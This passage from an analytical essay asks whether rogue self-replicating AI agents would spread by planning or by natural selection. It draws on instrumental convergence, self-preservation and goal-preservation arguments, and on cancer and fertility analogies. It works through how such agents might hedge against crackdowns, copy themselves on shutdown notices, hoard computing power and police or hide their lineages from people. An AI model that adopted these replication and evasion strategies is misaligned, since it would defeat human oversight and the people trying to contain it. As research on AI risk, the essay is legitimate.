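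Foresight could also help doctors cure some tumours. Doctors often wait for a relapse before trying a second drug, by which time some cells may already resist it. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Unveil New Treatment Strategy That Could Outsmart Cancer* (2026) describes a mathematical study that recommends switching drugs while the tumour is still shrinking. This fits the arithmetic of the paired changes, where a smaller population had fewer chances to produce the variant it needed. Small clinical trials of the strategy have started.

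The planner in all these cases is a human physician, so the cases are evidence about the value of foresight, not about how an AI agent would behave. If rogue agents could evolve but not plan, the people trying to contain them would have the same advantage as the physician, who can plan ahead. Those people would lose much of that advantage if the agents could plan too.

### Forecasts fail, and opponents plan too

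A similar plan failed in melanoma, a skin cancer. In mice, four weeks on a drug followed by two weeks off kept tumours under control for seven months, while tumours treated continuously became resistant after two months. Gonzalez-Cao, Mayo de las Casas and colleagues (2021), in *Intermittent BRAF inhibition in advanced BRAF mutated melanoma*, randomly assigned 70 patients to continuous treatment or treatment with scheduled breaks. Median time without progression was 6.9 months with breaks and 16.2 months without. An earlier randomised trial of similar drugs had found 5.5 months with breaks and 9.0 without.

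The statistical evidence of harm is fairly weak, and neither trial found a difference in overall survival, but neither supported the prediction from mice. Both trials followed fixed schedules instead of adjusting treatment to each tumour, and both began with eight to twelve weeks of continuous treatment. The Moffitt team had blamed a long initial course for the failure of an earlier trial of intermittent hormone treatment and might say the same here, though nobody has shown that this was the reason.

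Tumour cells can't anticipate the physician, but rogue agents would face people who can anticipate their plans. If the authorities learn that agents are saving resources for a crackdown in June, they can act in April or wait until the agents have used up their reserves. A planner that expects this has to guess what the authorities believe about its plans, and the authorities have to guess what the planner believes about theirs. An evolved rule for saving is cruder, but it doesn't depend on a predicted date, so people can't defeat it just by changing the date.

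### When variety beats a good plan

Copies with the same weights and notes will probably draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. If that conclusion is wrong, they will all make the same mistake at once.

Suppose crackdowns come in two types, and preparing for one is useless against the other. The agents in a lineage of 1,000 estimate that the next crackdown has a 90% chance of being type A. If they all prepare for type A, the expected number of survivors is 900, but there is a 10% chance that none survives. Even if the 90% estimate is accurate every time, the lineage has only a 35% chance of lasting through ten crackdowns.

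Dividing the agents between the two preparations avoids this. The last two columns of the table give the typical share that survives each crackdown over a long series, if the lineage returns to the same division each time:

| Agents prepared for A and for B | Survivors of type A | Survivors of type B | Typical share surviving if A is 90% likely | Typical share surviving if A is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
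| 1,000 and 0 | 1,000 | 0 | None, eventually | None, eventually |
| 900 and 100 | 900 | 100 | 72% | 30% |
| 500 and 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 50% |

If the estimate is right, a planner that hedges in proportion to it does better than one that splits evenly. Even if the estimate is wrong, this hedge still does better as long as the true probability of type A is at least 73%. Below that, agents would do better to split evenly.

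Blind selection doesn't maintain an even split between agents prepared for type A crackdowns and agents prepared for type B, though. After a type A crackdown, only agents prepared for type A remain, and if one copy in 1,000 switches by chance, the regrown population gains about one agent prepared for type B per generation. A type B crackdown soon afterward might leave no survivors. Planners with identical reasoning could restore the split deliberately, for instance by having each copy pick its preparation at random in the agreed proportions.

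The agents can't prepare for a danger that none of them has thought of. A third type of crackdown would stop all 1,000 agents however they had divided themselves between A and B, whereas a population with random variation might contain a few agents that happened to survive. Tumours survive treatment in roughly this way, since a treatment may work against nearly every cell and still fail because of the few exceptions. Maastricht University's *Improving cancer patient outcomes via evolutionary game theory* quotes Staňková and Brown's view that maximum dosing succeeds only if the cells are similar and can't adapt quickly, which is rare in cancers that have spread widely.

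Variety is most valuable when one mistake could end the lineage and the agents have a poor idea of what might happen. The population also has to be large enough to contain rare variants, and a variant that needs several changes at once is unlikely to exist in it. When mistakes are small and agents learn of them quickly, a good plan should usually work better than variety, because the agents can correct the plan before the next decision.

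A planner that understood this could let some of its copies vary at random as insurance. Most random changes would make a copy worse, so the planner would lose some copies. It might also hesitate because a randomly altered copy may no longer share its parent's goals.

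## The goals a planning replicator would need

A planner hesitates to alter its copies only if it has a goal that it wants them to keep, and its skill at planning doesn't determine what that goal is. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. One of his examples is an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Such an agent might copy itself to count faster, but copying would then be an instrumental goal, one it has only because it serves another goal.

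### Six agents and one decision

The following agents differ in what they want, and one of them wants nothing:

- The errand agent wants to finish a task within the hour.
- The survivor wants this running instance of itself to continue.
- The collector wants as many copies of itself as possible.
- The archivist wants a set of weather records to exist in a hundred years, and nobody else is looking after them.
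- The sponsor wants a certain theorem proved and doesn't mind who proves it.
- The habit agent has no represented goal, but training has left it with a tendency to copy itself whenever it reads a shutdown notice.

The errand agent has an hour to finish a task that takes 90 minutes of work, which two instances can share equally. If making a copy takes ten minutes, the pair will finish after 10 + 45 = 55 minutes, so the agent copies itself at once. If it takes twenty minutes, the pair will finish after 65 and miss the deadline, so copying doesn't help. Either way, the agent has no reason to care whether any instance is still running after the deadline.

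The others have longer to think. Each controls eight units of computing power and runs on an unreliable machine, so it has a 50% chance of lasting the week however many units it keeps. A copy with four units on a better machine has a 75% chance. Each agent considers three options:

| Option | Chance that the original lasts | Expected number of instances running | Chance that at least one is running |
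|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all eight units | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Keep four and make one copy | 50% | 1.25 | 88% |
| Make two copies and stop | 0% | 1.5 | 94% |

The survivor cares only about the chance that the original lasts, which a copy doesn't improve. A copy might also become a competitor, because it inherits the goal that "this instance" should continue and takes those words to mean itself. So the survivor keeps all its units. The collector wants the largest expected number of instances, so it makes two copies and stops. The archivist needs at least one instance to look after the records, and it makes the same choice if the copies will care about the records too.

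The sponsor may leave no copies. If two copies would raise the chance of a proof by two percentage points, and another agent could raise it by three with the same eight units, the sponsor gives that agent the units and stops. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro writes in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) that systems can protect their aims either by replicating or by creating proxies that promote those aims.

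The habit agent acts without comparing the options. It carries on as before unless a shutdown notice arrives, and then it makes however many copies its training happened to make habitual.

The agents also differ in when they would wait and in what they would change about their successors:

| Agent | When it would wait | What it would change in its copies |
|---|---|---|
| Errand agent | Never, because the hour runs out | Anything that speeds up the task |
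| Survivor | For as long as it is safer alone | Their goal, so that they protect the original |
| Collector | If waiting leads to more copies in the end | Anything that makes them multiply faster |
| Archivist | If saving units makes the records safer | Their methods, but not their goal |
| Sponsor | If somebody better placed will soon be able to use the units | Anything that makes a proof more likely |
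| Habit agent | Until a notice arrives | Nothing on purpose |

The collector, which wants copies of itself above everything else, might end planning in its own lineage. If copies with a reliable habit of copying would multiply faster than copies that stop to plan, the collector should make the kind with the habit, as long as it still counts them as copies of itself.

### What a long-run plan requires

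The archivist and the collector choose the same strategy, although the archivist places no value on copies. A long-run reproductive plan therefore doesn't require an agent to want copies for their own sake. Wanting them isn't sufficient either, since a collector that cares only about how many copies are running at midnight would use up all its resources by then. If engraving the records on metal plates turned out to be safer than relying on software, the archivist would stop copying, but the collector would have no reason to stop.

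A long-run plan requires a goal that gives weight to the distant future. Suppose an agent can invest one unit now and get two back in ten weeks. If each week of delay makes a unit worth 5% less to the agent, the two units are worth 2 × 0.95¹⁰ = 1.20 today, so the investment is worthwhile. At 10% a week, they are worth only 0.70, so the agent does better to use its unit now. Bostrom notes that a very high discount rate could stop even a superintelligence from developing a useful technology.

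The goal also has to concern something beyond the present instance. People usually value their own survival for its own sake, but Bostrom points out that software agents can copy themselves exactly, so preserving any one instance need not matter much to them. He suggests that keeping the same goals is a key part of survival for such agents.

The agent also needs an attitude to risk, as the earlier comparison of fast-growing and cautious lineages showed. Suppose a fourth option has a 20% chance of producing ten surviving copies and otherwise produces none. The collector prefers this gamble to making two copies with a 75% chance each, because the expected number of survivors is 2.0 rather than 1.5. The archivist rejects it, because the chance that at least one copy survives to look after the records would fall from 94% to 20%.

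Finally, the agent needs enough confidence that its copies will keep the goal and cooperate. Let q be the archivist's confidence that a copy will still care about the records. Each copy then has a probability x = 0.75q of both surviving and caring. Making two copies and stopping succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)², while staying on with one copy succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5x. Two copies are better if x is above 0.5, which means that q has to be above two-thirds. The archivist has to be surer still if a copy that has lost the goal would destroy the records:

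| What a copy that loses the goal does | Make no copies | Make one copy and stay | Make two copies and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the records | Never | Confidence below 67% | Confidence above 67% |
| Destroys the records | Confidence below 50% | 50% to 91% | Above 91% |

These thresholds assume that one copy can lose the goal while the other keeps it. If a shared flaw would make both lose it together, the 67% in the first row rises to 89%.

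### The argument that many goals favour copying

Agents with many goals other than an archivist's might also copy themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would try to make copies of itself unless its designers took care. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's goals, improving one's thinking, and gaining better technology and more resources.

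Copying isn't a separate item on Bostrom's list. An argument for it along the same lines needs these premises:

1. The agent has a final goal that depends on what happens in the future.
2. The goal is more likely to succeed if an agent that shares it is running later.
3. A copy would be such an agent, and it wouldn't get in the original's way.
4. Copying serves the goal better than anything else the agent could do with the same resources.
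5. The agent recognises all this and acts on it.
6. The other premises hold for many different final goals.

The conclusion is that many planning agents will copy themselves, whatever they want in the end.

Bostrom defends the first two premises in his case for self-preservation, but he limits this argument to goals that extend some way into the future. Omohundro supports the third by observing that losing any one copy matters less when the copies are far apart. But he adds that the benefit depends on exactly how the goal is worded, and that the original will usually still want to preserve itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of its copies'. His later summary, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), states the claim conditionally. An agent that wants to play good chess should try to copy itself if it can play more chess that way.

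An agent with a modest goal isn't necessarily an exception. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there really are 32, and it would keep checking as long as it had nothing better to do. Limiting how much an agent wants is therefore a weak safeguard. The errand agent's time limit works better because checking after the first hour can't help it, though it might still make copies to check its work during that hour.

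Bostrom mainly has in mind a superintelligence without serious rivals. He says agents that cannot easily acquire resources, or that have competitors of similar power, may often find that expansion is not worth the resources it takes. A rogue agent running on slow hardware among others like it is much closer to this exception than to his main case.

### Useful to have and rational to pursue

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Likewise, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't gather resources first, since this would delay the delivery. Gallow's objection applies to the fourth premise of the argument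 for copying, because a copy can be useful without being worth making.

Gallow then asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. The agent would be equally likely to prefer either of two options, such as copying and not copying, because every set of desires that favours copying has an equally probable mirror image that favours not copying.

With more options, or several decisions in a row, he does find that the agent tends towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. For example, an agent might be able to take today's prize or wait and choose one of four later prizes. If its desires are random, it has a one-in-five chance of most wanting today's prize, so it waits four times in five. But an agent may also risk its survival to keep its choices open. If it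 can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again, an agent with random desires is more likely to play roulette.

These tendencies conflict in the case of copying. Copies may give a lineage more choices later, but making them also leaves more to chance, because the original can't be sure what its copies will do.

Gallow considers agents with random desires about every detail of how the world might go, including how they spend each minute. Such an agent may dislike copying itself as easily as it dislikes failure. Agents that developers have trained to do useful work are more likely to care about results, such as a repaired program or a finished report, so they would have a reason to copy themselves whenever this led to better results. This difference matters less than it seems to, because many of the jobs that people give to agents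 resemble the milk delivery. Gallow grants that training probably affects what an AI system wants, but sets this aside for the sake of argument and concludes that people need to study which desires future systems will actually have.

Another reply is that copying costs software almost nothing. Gallow answers a similar claim about superintelligence by saying that a cost is just something the agent doesn't want, so nobody can know the costs are low without knowing what the agent wants. A more practical answer for a rogue agent is that a copy uses scarce computing power that the agent could have used to pursue almost any goal directly.

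Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that these arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds the existing accounts inadequate. In the archivist's case, for example, making one copy raises the records' chances of survival compared with making none but lowers them compared with making two, so whether it promotes the goal seems to depend on the comparison. This is a problem for the claim that agents have a general reason to copy, but less of a problem for predicting what a particular agent will do, since a forecaster who knows the agent's goal can compare its options.

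Boudry denies that today's systems have drives of their own, so he would reject the first premise for them. If he is right that their "goals" are just narrow, context-dependent targets, most current agents are errand agents. The convergence argument would still apply to any agent whose errand took years, and a single badly worded instruction could give an agent such an errand.

### Agents that copy without wanting to

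The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides distinguished pursuing fitness from executing adaptations. An animal does things that helped its ancestors reproduce, but it need not have reproduction as a goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, makes a similar point about people. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but people came to value food and sex, and until Darwin they did not know that genetic fitness mattered. Salib doubts that many people even now would give up the goal of not starving in exchange for descendants who were 20% more fertile.

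Training can have the same effect. Salib describes an AI system that learned to open locked chests in a virtual world, using up one key for each chest. The system was rewarded only for opening chests, but training always included more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, an agent rewarded in training for starting extra instances whenever a job became heavy might keep starting them when it had no job to do.

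AI models could also learn self-preservation from their training text. *Existential Indifference* (2026) suggests that when models act to preserve themselves, they are most likely repeating a common pattern in human writing rather than reasoning that survival would be useful.

An agent can act from both habit and planning. The habit agent might read a shutdown notice, start copying itself out of habit, and then plan skilfully how to divide its eight units. Anyone reading that plan would probably conclude that the agent wanted copies. The earlier test, which shows the agent the sign without the danger, would be more informative. If the agent kept copying itself after confirming that the notice was meant for a different program, it would not be doing so to survive.

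The distinction matters for forecasting because a habit can spread through a population just as the number in the settings file can. Selection could eventually turn habits into something more like goals. Boudry allows that millions of rounds of natural selection in the wild might produce AI systems with drives and an instinct for self-preservation.

### The successor problem

An exact copy starts out with its parent's goal, but an agent that improves its copies can't be as sure that they will share its goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this problem robust delegation. The original agent decides exactly what its successor will be like, but the successor will be more capable, will learn things the original doesn't know, and needs some freedom to act on them. The original can't check every decision in advance, so it has to build a successor that will keep serving its goal unsupervised.

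Salib, a law professor, thinks this will make AI systems reluctant to improve themselves, for the same reasons people have for being wary of building them. He imagines a system that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful system to collect steel for it. The new system then starts to dismantle the old one's hardware.

A system and its successor may come into conflict even if they have the same goal. If each cares only about the paper clips it makes itself, they are competitors, even if one is an exact copy of the other. Salib expects goals of this kind to be common, because training rewards a system for what it does and not for what happens elsewhere. The conflict disappears if both systems care about the total number of paper clips in the world, whoever makes them.

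The goals of a successor that keeps learning can still drift. Suppose the original was rewarded in training for making paper clips, and learned to value bending metal because that was how it made them. A more capable successor might discover that casting clips in moulds earns more reward, and come to value casting. It would make more paper clips, but the original, which values bending, would regard it as a failure. The original can copy all its weights without understanding them, but it can't, at least with present methods, pick out its goals from among billions of weights and install them in a better system.

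Even a small chance of losing the goal in each generation adds up. If each generation keeps the goal with a probability of 95%, a line of descent has a 36% chance of still having it after twenty generations. At 99%, the chance is 82%. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of a single agent that rewrites itself. The agent's alignment with its original goal can decay exponentially if it is imperfect at choosing the best action, but not if its only flaw is a lack of knowledge.

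### Whether a rational agent protects its goal

In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro reasoned that an agent would be careful about changing its goals, because a change would affect everything it did afterwards. It would therefore study itself closely and make its goals explicit before changing anything. Gallow's calculations lend this some support. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose freely between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. If its desires are random, its favourite is equally likely to be any of three outcomes: keeping its desires and taking the first prize, keeping them and taking the second, or changing them and taking the first. Two of the three involve keeping its desires, so it keeps them two times in three.

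An agent can sometimes have reason to change its goals. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with one example, in which an agent adopts a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it and lets others see this, so that they leave it alone. Bostrom adds that an agent might come to value keeping promises for its own sake so that others will make deals with it, or drop part of a complicated goal to save storage. A rogue agent could give its copies slightly different goals from its own for any of these reasons.

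*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* goes further and denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals at all. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any of its goals. This may be right about rationality, but a planner that judges each option by its present goal will still usually give a low score to futures in which nobody pursues that goal. The objection is also weaker for copies than for self-modification. A parent that keeps running after giving its copy a different goal still has its own goal, and the copy may work against that goal.

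### Objections to Salib

*Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposing view that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so an AI system that can improve itself probably will. Salib doesn't deny this benefit, but claims that the danger of self-improvement outweighs it until the system knows how to make its successors share its goals.

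Salib thinks AI systems will understand the danger of self-improvement before they can do anything about it. Most people can follow the argument that a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can build one, and nobody has worked out how to control its goals. If AI systems acquire these abilities in the same order, they will be wary of self-improvement by the time they are capable of it. He therefore predicts that progress would level off near human ability if the decision were left to the systems. He concedes that people might keep building more powerful systems anyway, partly because of competition between firms and countries. A rogue agent has no developer to overrule it, so his argument may fit rogue agents better than the systems he had in mind.

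Some improvements are also much less risky than others. Salib accepts that moving to faster hardware is fairly safe, though he thinks a mind running at very high speed might develop new priorities. For agents whose distinguishing features are in text files, many improvements add a note or correct an instruction. The parent can read the whole change and undo it later in its own files, though not in copies that have already left.

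Salib's argument also assumes that the agent would object to what its successor does. The sponsor wouldn't mind being replaced by a system with entirely different interests, as long as that system was more likely to prove the theorem. In a footnote, Salib concedes the related point that an agent might gladly accept replacement by a successor that perfectly shared its priorities.

### How caution reduces variation

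Agents that protect their goals from change would give natural selection fewer variants to act on. In an earlier example, a population waited 100 generations on average for its first useful random edit. If the agents compare every copy with the original and delete 99% of the altered ones, the average wait rises to 10,000 generations, and if they delete all of them, no random edit survives.

Checking copies preserves the differences that already exist between lineages, because each copy accurately inherits its parent's strategy. Selection can therefore still favor some existing strategies over others, and may do so more efficiently, but only until the best one has taken over and no differences remain.

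A cautious agent also has no reason to forbid every change. As Bostrom notes, the argument for keeping goals applies only to final goals, and a sensible agent revises its instrumental ones all the time. The archivist could let its copies try different numbers of offspring or different reserves, provided that they all still cared about the records. How easily it can do this depends on what its copies inherit. If they inherit a text file, the line about reserves may be separate from the line about the records. If they inherit weights, training meant to change how they handle reserves could also change how they value the records, so the agent would have to be wary of almost any alteration.

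Not every agent would check its copies for changes. The survivor has reason to make sure that no copy becomes a rival, and the archivist has to protect the records. But the errand agent doesn't care what happens after the hour is up, the habit agent never checks, and the collector would welcome an altered copy that multiplied faster. In a mixed population, most of the new variation would therefore come from the agents that care least about their descendants' goals.

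## Whether selection overtakes a population of planners

If most new variation comes from the agents that care least about their descendants' goals, a population that starts with planners of every kind could gradually fill with agents that want little except more copies. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes a similar danger among minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Some devote part of their resources to things that people value, such as friendship and play, while others devote everything to competing. Bostrom feared that the competitors would slowly replace the rest, although nobody wanted this, and thought that in some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent it.

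Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a similar argument about AI. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread their own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. In his view, making some AI systems safe wouldn't be enough, because other developers would build less altruistic ones that outcompeted them. In most of his examples, people still do the copying, since he counts a system as fit if companies adopt it or rivals imitate it.

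For rogue planners, the argument needs four premises:

1. The planners differ in their final goals.
2. Their copies inherit these differences.
3. Some goals lead to more surviving copies than others.
4. Nothing suppresses the lineages that have those goals.

If all four hold for long enough, goals that favour copying come to dominate. The agents could still be excellent planners, but nearly all of them would be planning to make copies.

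### A lineage that spends a little on its goal

Suppose a lineage of copiers uses all its computing power to make copies and doubles every generation. An equally large lineage of record-keepers uses a little of its computing power to maintain weather records, and grows by a factor of 1.95 every generation. The number of record-keepers per copier is therefore multiplied by 1.95/2 = 0.975 each generation. After 100 generations, there are 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08 record-keepers per copier, so record-keepers make up about 7% of the population. After 200 generations, they make up about 0.6%.

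As before, the shares are the same if a shortage of machines cuts both lineages by the same proportion. In a population that stays at 1,000, there would be 74 record-keepers after 100 generations and about one after 273. The records would be safe for most of that time, since a few agents can look after them. A shrinking share does much more harm to an agent whose goal requires a large part of the world's computing power.

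### How often copies would have to lose the goal

A population descended from one escaped agent would start with no differences in final goals. Hendrycks expects variety among AI systems because users adapt them to different jobs, and because varied groups make better decisions and withstand shocks better. These are reasons to expect differences in skills and methods rather than in final goals. One of his examples is an army that has nurses and technicians as well as warriors, all of whom are on the same side. A rogue lineage could likewise contain many specialised agents with one final goal. Differences in final goals are much more likely if several agents escape separately, from different developers or with different instructions.

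Within a lineage, software can easily protect a goal stored as text. Suppose an agent stores three copies of its goal, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corruption per generation, and follows the majority version. It loses the goal only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same generation, which has a probability of about three in a trillion.

Other kinds of change are probably more dangerous than random corruption. An agent can keep its instruction file intact but move to a new model that interprets the same words differently. It can also learn something that changes what it wants, as in Salib's example of the successor that came to value casting over bending. The majority vote doesn't prevent either change. Checking a copy's behaviour might help, but only if the change shows up in the situations the parent thinks to test.

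How much drift matters depends on what the goal costs. Suppose a population consists entirely of record-keepers, a small fraction m of whose copies lose interest in the records each generation and become copiers. No copier ever changes back. If r is the number of copiers per record-keeper, then in the next generation it is roughly (2/1.95) × r + m. The table gives the number of generations until copiers make up half the population, both for this case and for one where looking after the records doesn't slow growth at all:

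| Copies that lose the goal each generation | Record-keepers multiply by 1.95, copiers by 2 | Both multiply by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 126 | 693 |
| 1 in a million | 401 | 693,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 674 | 693 million |

Making inheritance a thousand times more accurate delays copiers by only about 270 generations if they have a growth advantage, but makes the wait a thousand times as long if they have none. Checking copies is therefore a good defence only for agents whose goal doesn't slow their growth.

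These figures assume a population large enough for rare changes to occur in every generation. If there are only 1,000 agents and one copy in a million loses the goal, the first copier will take about 1,000 generations to appear. Its line will probably die out by chance, because its advantage is small. If the number of surviving copies varies at random (a Poisson distribution), the average wait for a line of copiers that lasts is roughly 20,000 generations.

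The length of a generation matters just as much. Hendrycks points out that evolution depends on the number of generations, not the time they take, and suggests that AI systems could fit several into a few minutes. At ten minutes each, 401 generations take less than three days. Ten-minute generations may be realistic for agents that only edit their own files. A replicator that has to find a new machine for every copy will be far slower, and at a week per generation, 401 generations take nearly eight years.

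### Expanding first and pursuing the goal later

The record-keepers' share of the population falls because they use computing power on the records while the copiers are still growing in number. They could instead copy as fast as possible now and look after the records later. If they postponed all work on the records for 100 generations, they would still make up half the population at the end of that time.

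They would also have far more to put toward their goal. If one lineage doubles every generation for 100 generations, another multiplies by 1.95 because it spends a little on the goal each time, and both then put everything they have into the goal, the slower lineage devotes only about a twelfth as much to it in total, including its earlier spending. Postponing is a mistake only if the goal can't wait, for instance because the records will decay in the meantime.

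Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, used this kind of reasoning against the idea that selection will eventually eliminate every value except self-interest. An agent that wants a universe full of happy people and one that wants a universe full of copies of itself both have reason to survive, gather resources and stop rivals from taking everything. If both do these things equally well, selection favours neither. He argued that selection does favour patience. Patient investors end up with more money than impatient ones, and over a thousand years the agents that cared most about the distant future should likewise gain the most influence.

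This isn't how evolution has worked so far, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals don't choose their actions by reasoning backwards from distant outcomes, so they multiply only if their drives lead them to. Parents also can't reliably pass on their values. Even a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, whose values gradually change what it does. Software agents might be free of both limitations, since they can plan a long way ahead and copy their goals.

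A related idea in AI safety research is the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system with bad goals could use to gain flexible influence over the distant future, a group of people competing with it, with similar resources, could use a similar strategy to gain about as much. Influence is flexible if its holder can later use it for any purpose. Applied to rogue agents, the assumption is that an archivist can use any strategy for expanding that a collector can.

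Carrying an unused goal needn't slow an agent much. One kilobyte of instructions is a billionth the size of a terabyte of weights. If carrying those instructions slowed growth by one part in a billion, a lineage that started with half the population would still have 49.98% after a million generations.

An agent also doesn't have to be especially patient to postpone its spending. While a lineage is doubling, each unit of computing power it invests now becomes two in the next generation. Even an agent that values the next generation 40% less than this one should wait, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 is more than 1. More patient agents behave differently only when growth slows. At 2% growth per generation, an agent that discounts the future by 5% will spend now, since 1.02 × 0.95 = 0.97, while one that discounts by 1% will keep expanding. A serious shared risk has a similar effect. If a crackdown has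 a 50% chance of ending the whole lineage in each generation, the expected return from doubling is only 2 × 0.5 = 1, so even a mildly impatient agent should spend now.

### When postponement doesn't work

Arguments for postponement often use the example of space settlement, where competition eventually ends because the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach. Once every reachable galaxy has been claimed, settlers can turn to their real goals. Competition between rogue agents on Earth might never end. Machines break down, owners take them back and new ones come into service, so lineages would have to keep competing for replacements even after they had filled every available machine.

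How much this matters depends on how often machines become vacant. Suppose one machine in ten becomes vacant each generation, and the vacant machines go to the lineages in proportion to the copies each produces. If record-keepers hold half the machines when they start spending at the old rate, their share will fall to 44% after 100 generations and to 7% after about 1,000. By then they may have done all they wanted. If every machine becomes vacant each generation, their share will fall to 7% after 100 generations.

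If the race never slows and the agents keep waiting for it to end, their goal has no effect. To an outside observer, a lineage of archivists that always puts off looking after the records would look the same as a lineage of collectors.

Some goals can't be postponed. Hendrycks compares an agent that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught. The second has more options, so he expects it to do better in general. An agent can put off a project such as looking after records, but if it breaks the law now and plans to obey it later, it has already given up its scruple. If obeying the law slows a lineage's growth by 2.5% per generation, the lineage falls to the same 7% after 100 generations. I think this is the best reply to the postponement argument. It suggests that selection among planners would leave a wide range of long-term projects but remove limits on how the agents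 pursue them.

The computing power that planning uses can also decide the outcome in a stable environment, where one rule works well for years. If planning reduces a lineage's growth per generation by 1% and brings no benefit, planners fall from half the population to 27% after 100 generations. Planners could write the rule down and plan only when something unusual happens, but they would then need a way to detect it.

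*Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano, objects to his optimism on the grounds that there is no principled way to put a precise probability on the future being good, because a vast number of factors, many of them unknown, will together affect the outcome. This is a reasonable objection to his overall conclusion, but it doesn't affect his narrower claim that patient agents with different goals can expand equally fast. That claim isn't comforting for people trying to contain rogue agents, because it implies that agents with harmless goals have as much reason to expand as agents that only want to copy themselves.

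### Agreements and enforcement among copies

Planners could also try to stop the fastest copiers. Bostrom's 2004 paper proposes a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could change which traits lead to success. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could thwart natural selection by preventing competitive struggles, and he recommends institutions that encourage cooperation. Both write mainly about what people should do, but a group of rogue agents could attempt something similar.

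Enforcement wouldn't need to catch many offenders. Suppose policing reduces the record-keepers' growth by 1%, so that they multiply by 1.93 instead of 1.95. They can then keep pace with the copiers by stopping 3.5% of the copiers in each generation, since 2 × 0.965 = 1.93. An animal's body similarly polices its own cells, which have nearly identical genes. It suppresses those that divide when they shouldn't, usually for decades, and cancer develops when this fails.

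But each record-keeper has a reason to leave policing to others. Those that do no policing multiply by 1.95 each generation, and the rest by 1.93. If the two groups start out equal, the first makes up 73% of the record-keepers after 100 generations, and by then there may be too few enforcers to hold back the copiers. Hendrycks cites the biologist John Maynard Smith's more general point that everybody may be better off in a group of altruists, but the group doesn't last if selfish individuals can exploit it.

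The record-keepers could agree to punish members that don't help with policing. Exact copies might not need this threat, because each could treat its own decision as evidence of what the others will do, as in the prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier. But this works only among agents that still reason alike, and a copy whose goal has changed is the one most likely to see its decision as separate from theirs.

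Enforcers also have to find the copiers. That is fairly easy within their own lineage, but a lineage that escaped from somewhere else may be hiding from people, which would also make it hard for other agents to find. Any copiers that the enforcers can't reach will multiply. Sharing records or channels also puts the enforcers at risk, because people who discovered those records or channels could shut down every member at once.

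People might also suppress some lineages. If the fastest-growing ones attract the most attention and people shut them down first, restraint leaves more surviving copies than rapid growth does. Selection would then favour agents that copy slowly, whether because of a goal, an agreement or a setting in a file.

### Human fertility

Humans are the best-documented case of planners whose goals differ from genetic fitness. Bostrom (2009) notes that fertility has fallen in rich countries. Over the three decades before Bostrom wrote, the world economy grew by about 3% a year, while population growth had slowed to just over 1%. People mostly didn't use the extra wealth to raise more children. Bostrom concludes that humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium. Our reproductive instincts and preferences about raising children don't maximise fitness, and evolution needs many generations to change them.

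Small families might still be a form of postponement. Parents with two children can spend more on each, and if those children do well enough, the parents may have more great-grandchildren than parents who had five. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this with records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants up to 2009. The descendants of smaller families had better school marks, more education and higher incomes. These advantages didn't lead to more children, so people who had small families left fewer descendants in the long run.

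In this population, limiting births reduced genetic fitness. The study covers one Swedish city in a period of low child mortality and growing prosperity. Extra resources for each child might matter more for survival in a famine or an epidemic, and a few generations may pass without either. Still, the study is good evidence that people can choose a way of life that leaves fewer descendants, and can do so for several successive generations.

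Whether selection eventually overtakes a population of planners depends on how far children inherit their parents' family size. Suppose half of all couples have one child and half have three, for an average of two. Three-quarters of the children then grow up in families of three. If people differ from the average by a fifth as much as their parents did, those from large families will have 2.2 children per couple and those from small ones 1.8. The new average is 0.75 × 2.2 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 2.1, so fertility has risen without anyone deciding to raise it. But if a new way of life also lowers everyone's family size by 0.3, the average falls to 1.8. In the Price equation, the transmission term then outweighs the selection term.

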